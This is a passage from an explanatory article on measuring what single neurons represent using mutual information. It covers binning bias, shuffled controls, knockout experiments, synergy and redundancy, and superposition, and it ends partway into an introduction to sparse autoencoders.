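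But if all 4,096 patterns produce different activations in a layer, that layer has exactly 12 bits of information about the input, however long you train the network. Saxe and colleagues checked this with bins as fine as the computer's numerical precision. Most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Only the smallest layers near the output lost any information, and only near the very end, when some activations were so close to −1 or 1 that the computer stored different values as the same number.

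They also repeated the original experiment. With tanh neurons and 30 bins, compression appeared as before. It didn't appear in any layer of ReLU neurons, and two other ways of estimating the information gave similar results. When they spaced the bins for the tanh network evenly along the weighted sum, compression disappeared from most layers. Their explanation, also given in the table above, is that training usually makes weights larger, which pushes tanh activations into the end bins.

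Saxe and colleagues then tested the claims about what causes compression and what it achieves. Tanh networks still compressed when every weight update used all the training data, which removes the randomness from the updates. Some networks that compressed did badly on new data, and some that didn't compress did well. The original authors replied that Saxe and colleagues had estimated the mutual information incorrectly.

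*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explained that the binned values had been measuring clustering. As training proceeds, inputs of the same class produce increasingly similar activations, which form clusters. A tight cluster occupies few bins, so the binned entropy falls. Clustering is a real change in the network, but it isn't a loss of information, because the exact activations can still identify every input.

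Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to the activations as part of the network's operation, to get a meaningful value for the information itself. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts this with the earlier studies, in which the noise or bins existed only in the measurement. If the noise is part of the network, later layers receive it too, and a layer can actually lose information. In these noisy networks too, clustering drove the fall in information about the input. But Goldfeld and colleagues reported new evidence that compression may not be what makes networks do well on new data.

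By 2022, the dispute about the measurement was largely settled. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* reports the proof that binned estimates measure clustering. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, conclude that the 2017 values at best measure clustering, not mutual information. They avoid the problem by training networks whose neurons can take only a few values, so that the bins are part of the network. The objection to the 2017 values is mathematical, so it still applies in 2026, and larger networks or better data can't remove it. The mathematics doesn't settle whether clustering helps networks with new data.

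### What this means for single neurons

The dispute casts doubt on scores that measure a neuron's mutual information with the raw input. A tanh neuron's score may fall during training only because its weights have grown. Comparing a tanh neuron with a ReLU neuron is also unreliable, because the same binning affects them differently.

Scores against a label or a named property are easier to trust, because clustering is often what you want to know about. If a neuron puts nearly all the 4s in one bin and everything else in the other, the next layer can easily use the difference. The binned score then describes how well the neuron separates the classes with those bins, even if it doesn't measure all the information in the activation.

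Another experiment by Saxe and colleagues shows why measuring information about named properties is more useful than measuring it about the raw input. They trained a linear network with 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that didn't. The hidden layer's information about the whole input didn't fall during training, but this total hid two changes. Information about the 30 relevant inputs increased, while information about the 70 irrelevant ones rose at first and then fell.

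Binned scores can also seem to break the data processing inequality, with a later layer scoring higher than an earlier one. This can happen because the bins are used only for measurement, and the next layer receives the unbinned activations. If a single neuron has more information about the digit than all the binned neurons before it combined, binning probably hid some of the earlier neurons' information.

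Choosing how close two activations must be to count as equal raises the same problem as choosing bins. In a 2022 research sprint, a small team tried to use mutual information to tell whether two networks compute their answers in the same way. They trained some networks to return the first bit of a five-bit sequence, and others to return a bit that had been chosen at random for each sequence. They divided the mutual information between two layers by the total information in both, expecting a ratio near 1 if the layers represented the same thing. They counted two activation patterns as the same if they differed by no more than 0.00001 per neuron on average.

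There are only 32 five-bit sequences, so with such a small tolerance a layer can easily have a different state for each, which gives it the full 5 bits whatever it computes. Any two such layers have a ratio of exactly 1. The networks trained on random answers seemed to keep slightly more information, but the team found the results hard to interpret and judged the experiment a poor test of their idea. One member said that the similarity measure had turned out to be arbitrary, and that the team had set thresholds more or less at random even though the thresholds could matter a great deal. Another noted that the team hadn't decided beforehand what different results would mean.

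### Information from nothing

More bins preserve more detail but need more data. Suppose you test a neuron on just ten images, one of each digit, and sort the activations into 30 bins. Most of the ten will probably land in a bin of their own, so those bins will seem to identify the digit. Even a neuron with random activations would score about 3 bits.

You can work out the size of this error for larger samples. An entropy calculated from counts is too low on average, because a small sample makes the values look less evenly spread than they are. For a variable with M possible values and a sample of N, the shortfall is roughly (M − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits, a formula that Hintze and Adami give in their appendix. Mutual information is the sum of the two variables' entropies minus the entropy of their joint table. If the neuron has R bins and the target has S values, the joint table has RS cells,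 and its shortfall is larger than the other two combined. The difference is

(RS − 1) − (R − 1) − (S − 1) = (R − 1)(S − 1)

so two variables that are really independent will seem to share, on average, about

(R − 1)(S − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

With 30 bins, 10 digits and 1,000 images, this is 29 × 9 / 1,386, or 0.19 bits. That is more than twice the average information per cell that Kuboki and colleagues found in monkeys. Fewer bins or more images reduce it quickly:

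| Bins | 1,000 images (bits) | 10,000 images (bits) | 60,000 images (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.019 | 0.003 |

For a single neuron and the full MNIST training set, the bias is negligible. It becomes a problem with few labeled examples, many classes or many bins. It can also distort comparisons, since a neuron scored on 1,000 images will tend to look more informative than the same neuron scored on 60,000, and the bias inflates the score more for a target with 100 values than for one with two.

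### Shuffled controls and bias correction

A shuffled control measures how high a neuron would score by chance. You shuffle only the labels, so that each activation is paired with the label of a random image. This destroys any real relationship but leaves the number of images, the bins and the frequency of each label unchanged. You then calculate the mutual information again, and repeat this many times. If the real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

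The same control shows that the 13.3-bit scores can't be evidence of what a neuron represents, because shuffling doesn't change them. If every image has a unique activation, every image still has one after you shuffle them, so the score remains 13.3 bits.

Panniello and colleagues used both shuffling and a correction for bias. Their mice felt a pole in one of two positions and had to lick for only one of them. For each cell, the researchers calculated the information about the pole's position, then shuffled the cell's responses among the trials 50 times to estimate how much information would appear by chance. They used uncorrected values for this test because these detect real effects more reliably. For the cells that passed, they subtracted an estimate of the bias, using the standard Panzeri-Treves correction, before reporting the values. Early in training, 25% to 35% of cells passed, depending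 on their depth in the brain, and 55% to 63% passed once the mice had learned the task.

You could also correct a score by subtracting the average shuffled score. This works well for a neuron that carries little information, but it can overcorrect for one that carries a lot. If a neuron turns on for every even digit and nothing else, half the cells in its joint table are always empty, so chance patterns inflate its score less than they inflate the shuffled scores.

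Testing many neurons also produces false positives. If you test 1,000 uninformative neurons and accept any that beat 95% of their shuffled scores, about 50 will pass. The highest score in a long ranking is also likely to be partly luck. You can deal with this by choosing the neurons on one set of images and scoring them again on another. But neither this nor shuffling corrects for badly placed bins or for properties that really do occur together, such as evenness and closed loops.

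### Why sets of neurons are harder

Each two-state neuron added to a layer doubles the number of possible patterns, so a layer of 20 has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Even if each of the 60,000 MNIST training images produced a different pattern, you would see less than 6% of the possible patterns. Each observed pattern would then occur with only one digit, so the layer would seem to identify the digit perfectly even if its neurons were random.

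This matters for relay information, which Hintze and Adami calculate from the joint states of many neurons. By the formula in their appendix, the error in the entropy of 20 neurons could be as large as 12.6 bits. They acknowledge that their sample is too small by this formula, but argue that the formula overestimates the error. The labels have an entropy of only 3.32 bits, so they expect a trained network's hidden layer to use only a few patterns. They measured the layer's entropy as 3.319 bits, which corresponds to about ten equally common patterns. The continuous activations also formed about ten clusters, roughly one per digit.

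This is a good reply if the measurement is right. With 60,000 images, the measured entropy could have been as high as 15.87 bits, so a lack of data can't explain a value as low as 3.319. But the labels' entropy doesn't guarantee such a low value, because different ways of writing a 4 could produce different patterns in the hidden layer while the network still answered "4" every time. The value is surprisingly low for a network with 96% accuracy, because it leaves almost no room for differences between images of the same digit. Anyone applying the method to another network should measure the entropy again.

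A low entropy can also hide many rare patterns. If ten common patterns cover 95% of the images and each of the other 3,000 images has its own pattern, the entropy is about 4.0 bits. That is the entropy of only 16 equally common patterns, although there are 3,010. If the rare patterns are random, they carry no information about the digit, but each still seems to identify it because it occurs only once. This adds 0.05 × 3.32, or 0.17 bits, of false information. Counting the patterns that occur only once is therefore worthwhile, as is running the shuffled control on the whole set of neurons as well as on single neurons.

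To study groups of cells, Panniello and colleagues trained a linear decoder to predict the pole's position from the whole group's activity, and tested it on held-out trials. They then calculated the mutual information between the decoder's predictions and the real positions. This avoided having to count activity patterns. Just ten cells with two bins each would have had 1,024 possible patterns, and the mice averaged only 187 trials a day. The table of predicted and real positions has only four entries, however many neurons there are, and patterns that the decoder picked up by chance don't help it on new trials. As with any probe, the result is a lower bound on the group's information about the position.

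## Does the network use the neurons that score high?

Mutual information scores come from watching a network run. They can't tell you what the network would do if a neuron behaved differently. To learn that, you have to interfere with the neuron, usually by knocking it out, and the result can disagree with the score in either direction. Here are three neurons you could add to the hidden layer of the XOR network without changing any of its answers:

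| Added neuron | Information shared with the output (bits) | Wrong answers after a knockout |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the OR neuron with no connection to the output | 0.311 | 0 of 4 |
| A copy of the OR neuron that the output neuron can do without | 0.311 | 0 of 4 |
| A neuron that is always at 1 | 0 | 2 of 4 |

The unconnected copy doesn't feed into any other neuron, so removing it doesn't change the output. In the next case, the output neuron adds the values of both OR neurons and subtracts twice the value of the AND neuron, which gives the right answer whether one or both OR neurons are working. The constant neuron adds 1 to the output neuron's sum for every input, and the threshold is 1.5 instead of 0.5 to compensate. Without the constant neuron, the sum never reaches the threshold and the network always outputs 0.

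These networks are contrived. Only experiments can show how often the same thing happens in networks that people train for a purpose, and the results of an early test were discouraging.

### Knocking out selective neurons

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) knocked out neurons in three image classifiers: a network with two hidden layers for MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet (a much bigger collection of photographs). The neurons in a convolutional network are arranged in grids called feature maps. Every neuron in a map applies the same weights to a different patch of the image, so the researchers knocked out a whole map at a time.

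Their main score was class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A neuron that responds to only one class scores 1, and a neuron with the same average for every class scores 0. Selectivity can rank neurons differently from mutual information. Barlow's ideal cell for the digit 4 has a selectivity of 1 but only 0.47 bits of information about the digit. A neuron that turns on for every even digit has 1 bit but a selectivity of 0.38. Morcos and colleagues therefore ran their experiments with both scores.

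If a network relied on its selective neurons, removing them should increase its average error on test images the most. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between selectivity and this increase in error was only 0.095, and many highly selective neurons could be removed with hardly any effect. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so the less selective feature maps tended to matter more. In the ImageNet network, selective feature maps mattered no more than the others. Morcos and colleagues judged mutual information a poor predictor overall too, although it seemed to be related to the increase in error in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

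They warned that explaining a network by its most selective neurons could be misleading, which seems fair. They also suggested that such neurons may be harmful, but removing a neuron that a network doesn't need wouldn't necessarily improve the network. They measured selectivity only for whole classes, so a neuron that responds only to vertical edges could have a low score and still do something specific and useful.

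Redundancy probably explains part of the result. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on the same CIFAR-10 photographs and disabled more and more feature maps in random order. The five networks that did best on new images withstood this better than the five that did worst. Networks that had to memorise randomly shuffled labels were more fragile than networks trained on the correct labels.

Batch normalization, a training technique that keeps the sums entering each neuron within a standard range, also made networks more robust to knockouts. It made the feature maps less selective but increased their mutual information with the class. In such a network, a feature map can therefore score high even if the network doesn't need it.

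### Ranking neurons within a layer

Amjad and colleagues suspected that comparing neurons from different layers was part of the problem. In their fully connected networks for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, they ranked neurons by entropy, by mutual information with the correct label, or by the highest information about any one class. They then knocked out neurons in that order without restoring any, because losing a single neuron often had too little effect to measure.

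When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the hidden neurons of their MNIST networks together by mutual information, removing the lowest-scoring neurons first did more damage than removing neurons at random. It should have done less if high-scoring neurons mattered most. The extra damage was mild in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and severe in networks trained with dropout.

Because the scores of single neurons tend to rise with depth, removing the lowest-scoring neurons removes the first hidden layer, which leaves the second without information about the input. In the dropout networks, most first-layer neurons scored below every second-layer neuron, and accuracy fell rapidly as the number of removed neurons approached 100, the size of the first layer.

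This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each of several groups disappears or reverses when you pool the groups. Suppose first-layer neurons each have 0.1 to 0.3 bits of mutual information, and removing one lowers accuracy by 6 to 8 points. Suppose also that second-layer neurons each have 0.5 to 0.7 bits, and removing one lowers accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Within each layer, neurons with more information could matter more, but in a single ranking of the whole network, neurons with more information would tend to matter less.

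When Amjad and colleagues ranked the neurons in each layer separately, mutual information generally did predict how much removing neurons would harm their ReLU networks. In the clothing networks, removing the 50 lowest-scoring of the second layer's 100 neurons had a negligible effect, and removing those with the most mutual information did the most harm.

The CIFAR-10 networks had four hidden layers, of 250, 500, 250 and 500 neurons. In the third, only about 70 neurons seemed to be active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while removing all the others made almost no difference. In the fourth layer, 100 of the highest-scoring neurons were enough for full performance, but the network failed completely only after about 250 of them were removed.

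These figures support the score, but they also show that much of its success comes from the easy task of separating inactive neurons from active ones. If 180 of a layer's 250 neurons are inactive, any sensible score will put them at the bottom, and the result is little evidence of whether it can rank the other 70. In the second layer of the MNIST networks, where most neurons were informative, removing neurons by rank had only a slightly different effect from removing them at random. Amjad and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. They found a similarly small difference in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, which they attribute to synergy, because those neurons varied a lot but individually had little information about the class.

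Scoring neurons by their highest information about any one class was less reliable. In the second layer of the clothing networks, removing the neurons that ranked lowest on this measure did more harm than removing neurons at random. Amjad and colleagues point out that such a ranking can fail when one class is particularly easy to recognise. Every neuron may get its highest score from that class, and the ranking then doesn't reflect the information needed to tell the other classes apart.

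Simpson's paradox doesn't fully reconcile the two studies. Morcos and colleagues had also analysed the layers of their convolutional networks separately, and found that the negative correlation with selectivity in the CIFAR-10 network came mostly from the early layers, while later layers showed no relationship. Combining data from different layers can't explain a negative correlation found within individual layers.

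Batch normalization may be part of the remaining difference. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks by default, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak link between scores and damage when they trained their own networks with it. The link was also weak in networks with sigmoid neurons, whose activations range smoothly from 0 to 1. So there is good evidence that mutual information predicts damage within a layer in small, fully connected ReLU networks without batch normalization, but the evidence is doubtful for other networks.

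### Damage to one class at a time

Overall accuracy can hide damage to individual classes. If a network loses its ability to recognise one class in a hundred, its accuracy falls by only about one percentage point. Amjad and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed units from AlexNet, an image classifier. Removing the ten units in one layer that were most informative about a particular type of scene reduced the network's probability of detecting that scene by more than 40% on average, even though removing single units had little effect on overall accuracy.

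Meyes and colleagues (2019) found that removing two neurons together often did more damage than removing each alone did in total. Removing neurons specific to one class could also improve recognition of an unrelated class, so an average over classes can mix gains with losses.

The relay studies, most recently Hintze and colleagues (2025), also linked their scores to impaired performance on particular digits or remembered values. But relay information describes sets of neurons, so these results don't validate ordinary scores for single neurons.

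A neuron's response can also look meaningful without being important. AlKhamissi (2022), in *Epiphenomenal representations of abstract rules in a connectionist model*, trained an agent with a recurrent network and an associative memory on a matching task, in which it had to compare an item with one it had seen earlier. Networks trained on tasks like this can develop neurons that respond selectively to abstract rules. AlKhamissi concluded that such neurons aren't necessarily central to what the network does, though researchers often assume they are.

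### Prediction without causation

Redundancy is one reason why information and knockouts disagree, and synergy is another. In *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022) found clear cases of synergy in Markov brains that they evolved to perform a memory task.

The brain had eight memory nodes and received one random bit at each step. Its five outputs had to repeat the bits it had received 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 steps earlier. Of 250 evolutionary runs, each 40,000 generations long, 100 produced a brain that did this perfectly.

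Bohm and colleagues calculated how much information each of the 255 possible sets of memory nodes had about the correct value of each output at the next step. They then looked for the smallest set S that predicted an output Y well enough, meaning that

I(S;Y) ≥ θH(Y)

where θ is the share of the uncertainty that the set has to remove. They call the number of nodes in this smallest set the fragmentation of the information. In the simplest brain, a single node predicted each output perfectly, so the fragmentation was 1 throughout. In another brain, the bit from eight steps earlier had a fragmentation of 2. Neither node of the pair had any information about it alone, but together they determined it completely. Bohm and colleagues compare this to a one-time pad, a cipher in which the message looks random to anyone without the key.

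Suppose the brain computes this output as the XOR of the two nodes. If you knock one out by fixing it at 0, the output copies the other node, which is unrelated to the correct bit, so the output is right only half the time. The brain can't do this part of the task without the node you knocked out, even though that node's score was zero.

Two sets of nodes can both predict an output perfectly even though the brain computes it from only one of them. Bohm and colleagues call the other set's success coincidental prediction. Inspecting the wiring can sometimes identify this set, because nodes with no connections that could affect the output can't be its cause. If both sets have such connections, you may need to change each in turn and see whether the output changes.

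### Stimulus and choice in the mouse brain

Knocking out cells one by one is much harder in an animal than in a computer, so neuroscientists often use the animal's choices as a partial substitute. Intersection information, the measure that Pica and colleagues tested on rats, estimates how much of a cell's information about the stimulus also informs the choice. Panniello and colleagues used it in their study of mice that learned to lick for only one position of a pole. They also scored each cell against the pole's position and against the mouse's decision to lick, using its activity in the first second after the pole arrived, before the mouse was due to respond:

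| | Pole's position | Mouse's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Informative cells early in training | 25–35% | 11–20% |
| Informative cells after learning | 55–63% | 52–61% |
| Increase in the average score | 2.4 to 3.9 times | 4.2 to 10.9 times |

The ranges cover four depths in the touch-processing area of the brain. The cells had information about the pole from the start. Their average information about the choice was close to zero at first and grew as the mice learned. After learning, most of the cells with information about the pole also had information about the choice.

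Some of this overlap is automatic, because a mouse's choices are unrelated to the pole's position when it guesses but come to match it as the mouse learns. Once the mouse chooses correctly on 75% of trials, a cell that tracks the position perfectly carries about 0.19 bits of information about the choice, even if the cell has nothing to do with choosing. Panniello and colleagues controlled for this by leaving out trials until accuracy was 75% at every stage of learning. Information about the choice still increased between the first stage and the last, so the closer match between position and choice couldn't explain the whole increase. From the intersection information, they concluded that the mice also came to use the available information about the pole more efficiently.

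Intersection information can narrow down the candidates, but to find out whether the mouse uses a cell's information, you would have to intervene on the cell's activity and see whether the choice changes. If two cells always have the same activity, they have the same intersection information, even if only one of them connects to whatever makes the mouse lick. Intersection information also can't exceed a cell's mutual information with the choice, so it is zero for a cell that matters only in combination with another, like the nodes in the one-time pad.

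### What to put in the neuron's place

The result of an intervention also depends on the value you substitute for the neuron's activation. In the original XOR network, the OR and AND neurons have the same mutual information with the input, the same mutual information with the output and the same relay information. Whether they do equal damage when you replace them depends on the replacement:

| Replacement value | Wrong answers without the OR neuron | Wrong answers without the AND neuron |
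|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 1 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| The neuron's own average (0.75 or 0.25) | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| A random draw from the neuron's own activations | 1.25 of 4 on average | 1.25 of 4 on average |

The OR neuron seems twice as important as the AND neuron if you fix each at 0, and half as important if you fix each at 1. This is because the OR neuron is usually at 1 and the AND neuron is usually at 0, and fixing a neuron at the value it rarely takes does more damage.

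Replacing a neuron with its average also removes the disagreement over constant neurons. A neuron that is always at 1 has an average of 1, so the replacement changes nothing, which agrees with its information score of zero. The average or a random draw is better for testing whether the network uses the information in a neuron, because both remove the neuron's link to the input but keep its typical level. Zero is better for testing whether you could delete the neuron to make the network smaller.

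Replacing a neuron's output with its average sometimes does more damage than replacing it with zero. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that setting feature maps to their average did significantly more damage than setting them to zero, so they used zero in all their knockouts. Amjad and colleagues also used zero, but in a few cases their networks performed slightly better with the average.

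One possible reason for the extra damage is that many ReLU neurons output 0 for most images. If a neuron outputs 0 for nine images in ten and 10 for the tenth, its average is 1, a value it never has. Setting it to 0 changes the next layer's input for only one image in ten, while setting it to 1 changes that input for every image.

The tanh neurons in Hintze and Adami's digit networks have zero in the middle of their range, so a neuron that switches between values near −1 and 1 may never be at zero. Replacing a neuron's value with a random draw from its own activations avoids values the neuron never takes, but you have to repeat the draw many times to get a stable result. Even then, the drawn value may never occur together with the current values of the other neurons.

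## Is the single neuron the right unit of representation?

Scoring neurons one at a time works best if a network stores each piece of information in its own neuron. Ordinary training often spreads information over many neurons instead. One neuron can also respond to several unrelated things, which is why Clancy doubts that the neuron is the right unit. If every neuron in a layer has a low score, the layer may lack the information, or you may have to read several neurons together to find it.

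Two neurons are enough to show this. Suppose a hidden layer copies the two inputs of XOR, one to each neuron, and later layers work out the answer. Like the inputs they copy, neither neuron has any information about the answer alone, but together they have the full bit. Here is how that layer compares with two others:

| Hidden layer | One neuron (bits) | Other neuron (bits) | Both together (bits) |
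|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the two inputs | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR and AND neurons | 0.311 | 0.311 | 1 |
| Two copies of the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the three layers completely determines the answer. But if you searched them for neurons that represent the answer, you would find two perfect candidates among the answer copies, two weak ones in the OR and AND layer, and none among the input copies.

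### The same information on different axes

A neuron's score can also change when the layer has merely rearranged what it stores. Take two independent features of an image, f₁ and f₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. A layer could give each feature its own neuron, or it could store their sum in one neuron and their difference in another:

| f₁ | f₂ | Sum neuron (f₁ + f₂) | Difference neuron (f₁ − f₂) |
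|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The sum neuron is at 2 or −2 half the time, which determines f₁, and at 0 the other half, when f₁ could be either value. It therefore has 0.5 bits of information about f₁. It also has 0.5 bits about f₂, and the same is true of the difference neuron. Adding the two neurons' activations gives 2f₁, which has the full bit about f₁ and no information about f₂. This combination is a feature direction, and no single neuron in the layer matches it.

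| Target variable | A neuron for f₁ alone (bits) | The sum neuron (bits) | Both mixed neurons added up (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| f₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Whether f₁ and f₂ are equal | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is misleading. The sum neuron is 0 exactly when the features differ, so its highest score is for "the features are equal". Naming neurons by their highest score would label it an agreement detector, even if the rest of the network only uses f₁ and f₂ separately.

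The layer as a whole has 2 bits about the two features whether or not it mixes them, as long as the mixing is invertible and so can be undone. The scores of single neurons, however, depend on the proportions of the mix. A neuron that computes f₁ + 0.5f₂ has four possible activations, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, one for each combination of features, so it has 1 bit about each feature. If you sort its activations into two bins split at zero, it keeps the whole bit about f₁ and loses the bit about f₂.

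Real networks seem to differ in the axes their neurons use. *Convergent Learning* trained four image classifiers from different random starting weights. All four reached about 58.7% accuracy on ImageNet, and many neurons in one had an almost perfect counterpart in another. In the first layer, though, the correlation between a neuron and its best available match ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. For the poorly matched neurons, the paper reports signs that small groups in two networks covered the same set of features along different axes. A neuron from such a group may represent something that a second training run would have divided among its neurons differently.

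### Splitting information into parts

Mutual information can't distinguish redundancy from synergy by itself. Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning*, explain why with the two sources of input to a neuron, but the reasoning also applies to two neurons S₁ and S₂ with information about a target Y. Partial information decomposition divides what they have into four parts:

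I(S₁,S₂;Y) = redundant + unique to S₁ + unique to S₂ + synergistic

I(S₁;Y) = redundant + unique to S₁

I(S₂;Y) = redundant + unique to S₂

You can measure the three terms on the left, I(S₁,S₂;Y), I(S₁;Y) and I(S₂;Y), but three equations aren't enough to find the four unknown parts on the right. Subtracting the two single scores from the joint score gives only synergy minus redundancy. This difference is 1 bit for the copies of the XOR inputs and 0.38 bits for the OR and AND neurons. For the two mixed neurons and f₁ it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the mixed neurons might have no synergy and no redundancy, or equal amounts of both.

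To get a fourth equation, you have to define one of the parts, usually redundancy, and researchers have proposed many conflicting definitions. Paul Williams and Randall Beer, who introduced the method in 2010, measure how much information each neuron gives about each value of the target and take the smaller amount for each value. Each mixed neuron gives 0.5 bits about either value of f₁, so their redundancy is 0.5 bits and their synergy must also be 0.5 bits.

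A later definition, which Ehrlich and colleagues use, measures redundancy using the cases that both neurons' activations rule out. If both features are +1, the sum neuron is at 2 and the difference neuron is at 0. Both activations rule out the cases where the features differ, which leaves "both features +1" and "both features −1". f₁ is +1 in half of the remaining cases, as usual, so the redundancy is zero. The other combinations give the same result. By this definition, the mixed neurons also have no synergy, and each has 0.5 bits of unique information.

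### How many neurons does an average piece of information need?

Ehrlich and colleagues use the decomposition to calculate what they call representational complexity. With more than two neurons, the information divides into many more parts. One part might be available from neuron 3 alone or from neurons 1 and 2 together, but from nowhere else. For each part α, let Π(α) be its size in bits and m(α) the smallest number of neurons that provide it. In this example m is 1, because neuron 3 is enough. The complexity is the average of m, weighted by size:

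C = Σ Π(α) m(α) / I(S;Y)

where S is the whole layer. If C is 1, all the information is available from single neurons. If C equals the number of neurons in the layer, you learn nothing until you have read them all.

| How the layer stores the target | Complexity |
|---|---|
| 16 values, one neuron for each | 1 |
| 4 values as two binary digits, each stored in two neurons | 1.21 |
| 16 values as four binary digits, one neuron each | 1.67 |
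| XOR of two neurons with eight levels each | 1.89 |
| The same idea with three neurons | 2.83 |

The XOR value should arguably be 2, since neither neuron alone gives any information about the answer. Ehrlich and colleagues attribute the small shortfall to their definition of redundancy. The shortfall is much larger for neurons with only two levels. When two neurons that copy the XOR inputs are both at 0, the answer is 0, but that is true of only one of the three input pairs that contain a 0. Learning only that at least one neuron is at 0 lowers the probability of the correct answer from 1/2 to 1/3, so the redundancy is log₂ [(1/3) / (1/2)], or −0.58 bits. The decomposition offsets this by assigning 0.58 bits of unique information to each neuron, which gives a complexity of 1.42. A complexity well below 2 therefore doesn't guarantee that either of two neurons is informative alone.

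To apply the measure to real networks, Ehrlich and colleagues trained networks whose neurons can take only four or eight values. Their MNIST network had seven layers, three of them five neurons wide. With eight values per neuron, it classified 99.9% of the training images and 95.1% of the test images correctly, averaged over 20 training runs. The complexity of the three narrow layers with respect to the digit fell during training and was lower in later layers than in earlier ones. It seemed to approach 1, the complexity of the network's ten output neurons.

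The network might have been copying the format of its output, so the researchers also trained it to give the digit in binary code, which has a complexity of 1.46. The complexity of the hidden layers still fell, and ended below that of the output. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the complexity of two five-neuron layers hardly changed for the first ten passes through the data, then dropped almost to 1.

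These results support scoring single neurons, at least for information about the correct label in layers near the output of a trained network. The support is weaker early in training, when more of the information was available only from combinations of neurons. By the end of training, complexity was also consistently higher on test images than on training images. In networks trained to memorise randomly shuffled labels, complexity peaked after about 200 passes, then fell for the training images but stayed high for the test images.

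The measure is hard to use on wider layers because the number of parts into which the information is divided grows from 7,579 for five neurons to more than 7.8 million for six. Ehrlich and colleagues reject analysing only five randomly chosen neurons, because information that seems to require two of them could be available from a single neuron outside the sample, and information that requires six neurons would go unnoticed. They prefer to join neurons into groups and treat each group as one variable. The true complexity then lies between the grouped value and that value multiplied by the number of neurons per group. With 100 neurons in five groups of 20, a grouped value of 1.2 would mean a true complexity between 1.2 and 24.

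### A cheaper summary

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, avoid calculating the parts at all. They show that you can find certain averages over the parts from ordinary mutual information, whichever definition of redundancy you prefer. One is the average degree of redundancy:

r = [ I(S₁;Y) + … + I(Sₙ;Y) ] / I(S;Y)

One measure is the average number of single neurons that can provide a given piece of the information. The other, the average degree of vulnerability, v, replaces each neuron's score with its conditional mutual information given all the other neurons. It is the average number of neurons whose individual loss would make a given piece of the information unavailable.

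Here are the two averages for layers of the kinds described so far:

| Layer | Target variable | Redundancy r | Vulnerability v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the answer | XOR answer | 2 | 0 |
| Copies of the two inputs | XOR answer | 0 | 2 |
| OR and AND neurons | XOR answer | 0.62 | 1.38 |
| Separate neurons for f₁ and f₂ | f₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Sum and difference neurons | f₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Ten neurons, one for each digit | Digit | 1.41 | 0 |

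If r is below 0.5 and none of the parts is negative, more than half the layer's information is unavailable from any single neuron, so a ranking of single neurons will miss most of it. This makes r a useful check before interpreting a ranking. Calculating it for a layer of n neurons requires only n + 1 mutual information values.

Neither average detects a change of axes, though, so the layer with a separate neuron for f₁ has the same values as the one that mixes f₁ with f₂. Vulnerability also measures loss of information rather than loss of function. In the layer with a neuron for each digit, v is zero because any nine neurons determine the tenth. If all nine are off, the digit must be the missing one. But if you removed the neuron for 4, the next layer might have no way to recognize a 4 from the other nine being off.

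### More features than neurons

You can separate two features that are mixed across two neurons by choosing better axes. This doesn't work in superposition, where a layer encodes more features than it has neurons, because there are too few axes to give each feature its own.

Interest in superposition grew out of work on language models. Researchers at first hoped that single neurons would be the units they could interpret, but found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, 2025). In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as an explanation. If most features are absent from most inputs, a network can give each feature its own direction and tolerate some overlap between the directions, because overlapping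 features are seldom present together. They showed that very small networks can learn to do this.

Measuring information in bits shows why rare features can share a neuron with little loss. Suppose a neuron turns on for cars and for cats' legs, which are equally common and never appear in the same image. When the neuron is off, the image has no car. When it is on, there is a 50% chance that the image has a car.

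| How often each feature appears | Most a neuron could have about cars (bits) | What the shared neuron has (bits) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 image in 4 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 38% |
| 1 image in 100 | 0.081 | 0.061 | 75% |
| 1 image in 1,000 | 0.0114 | 0.0094 | 82% |

With rare features, the neuron is off for nearly every image, so the ambiguity seldom comes up. When it does, a second neuron that responds to cars but not to cats could resolve it. A neuron can therefore remove most of the uncertainty about a property without being dedicated to it. Its low specificity shows this. When cars and cats each appear in 1 image in 100, cars account for only 43% of the neuron's variation.

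### Searching for feature directions

In 2023, two groups of researchers began to use sparse autoencoders to find the features in language models. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations x as a much longer list of numbers f, most of which are zero, and then to reconstruct the activations from that list:

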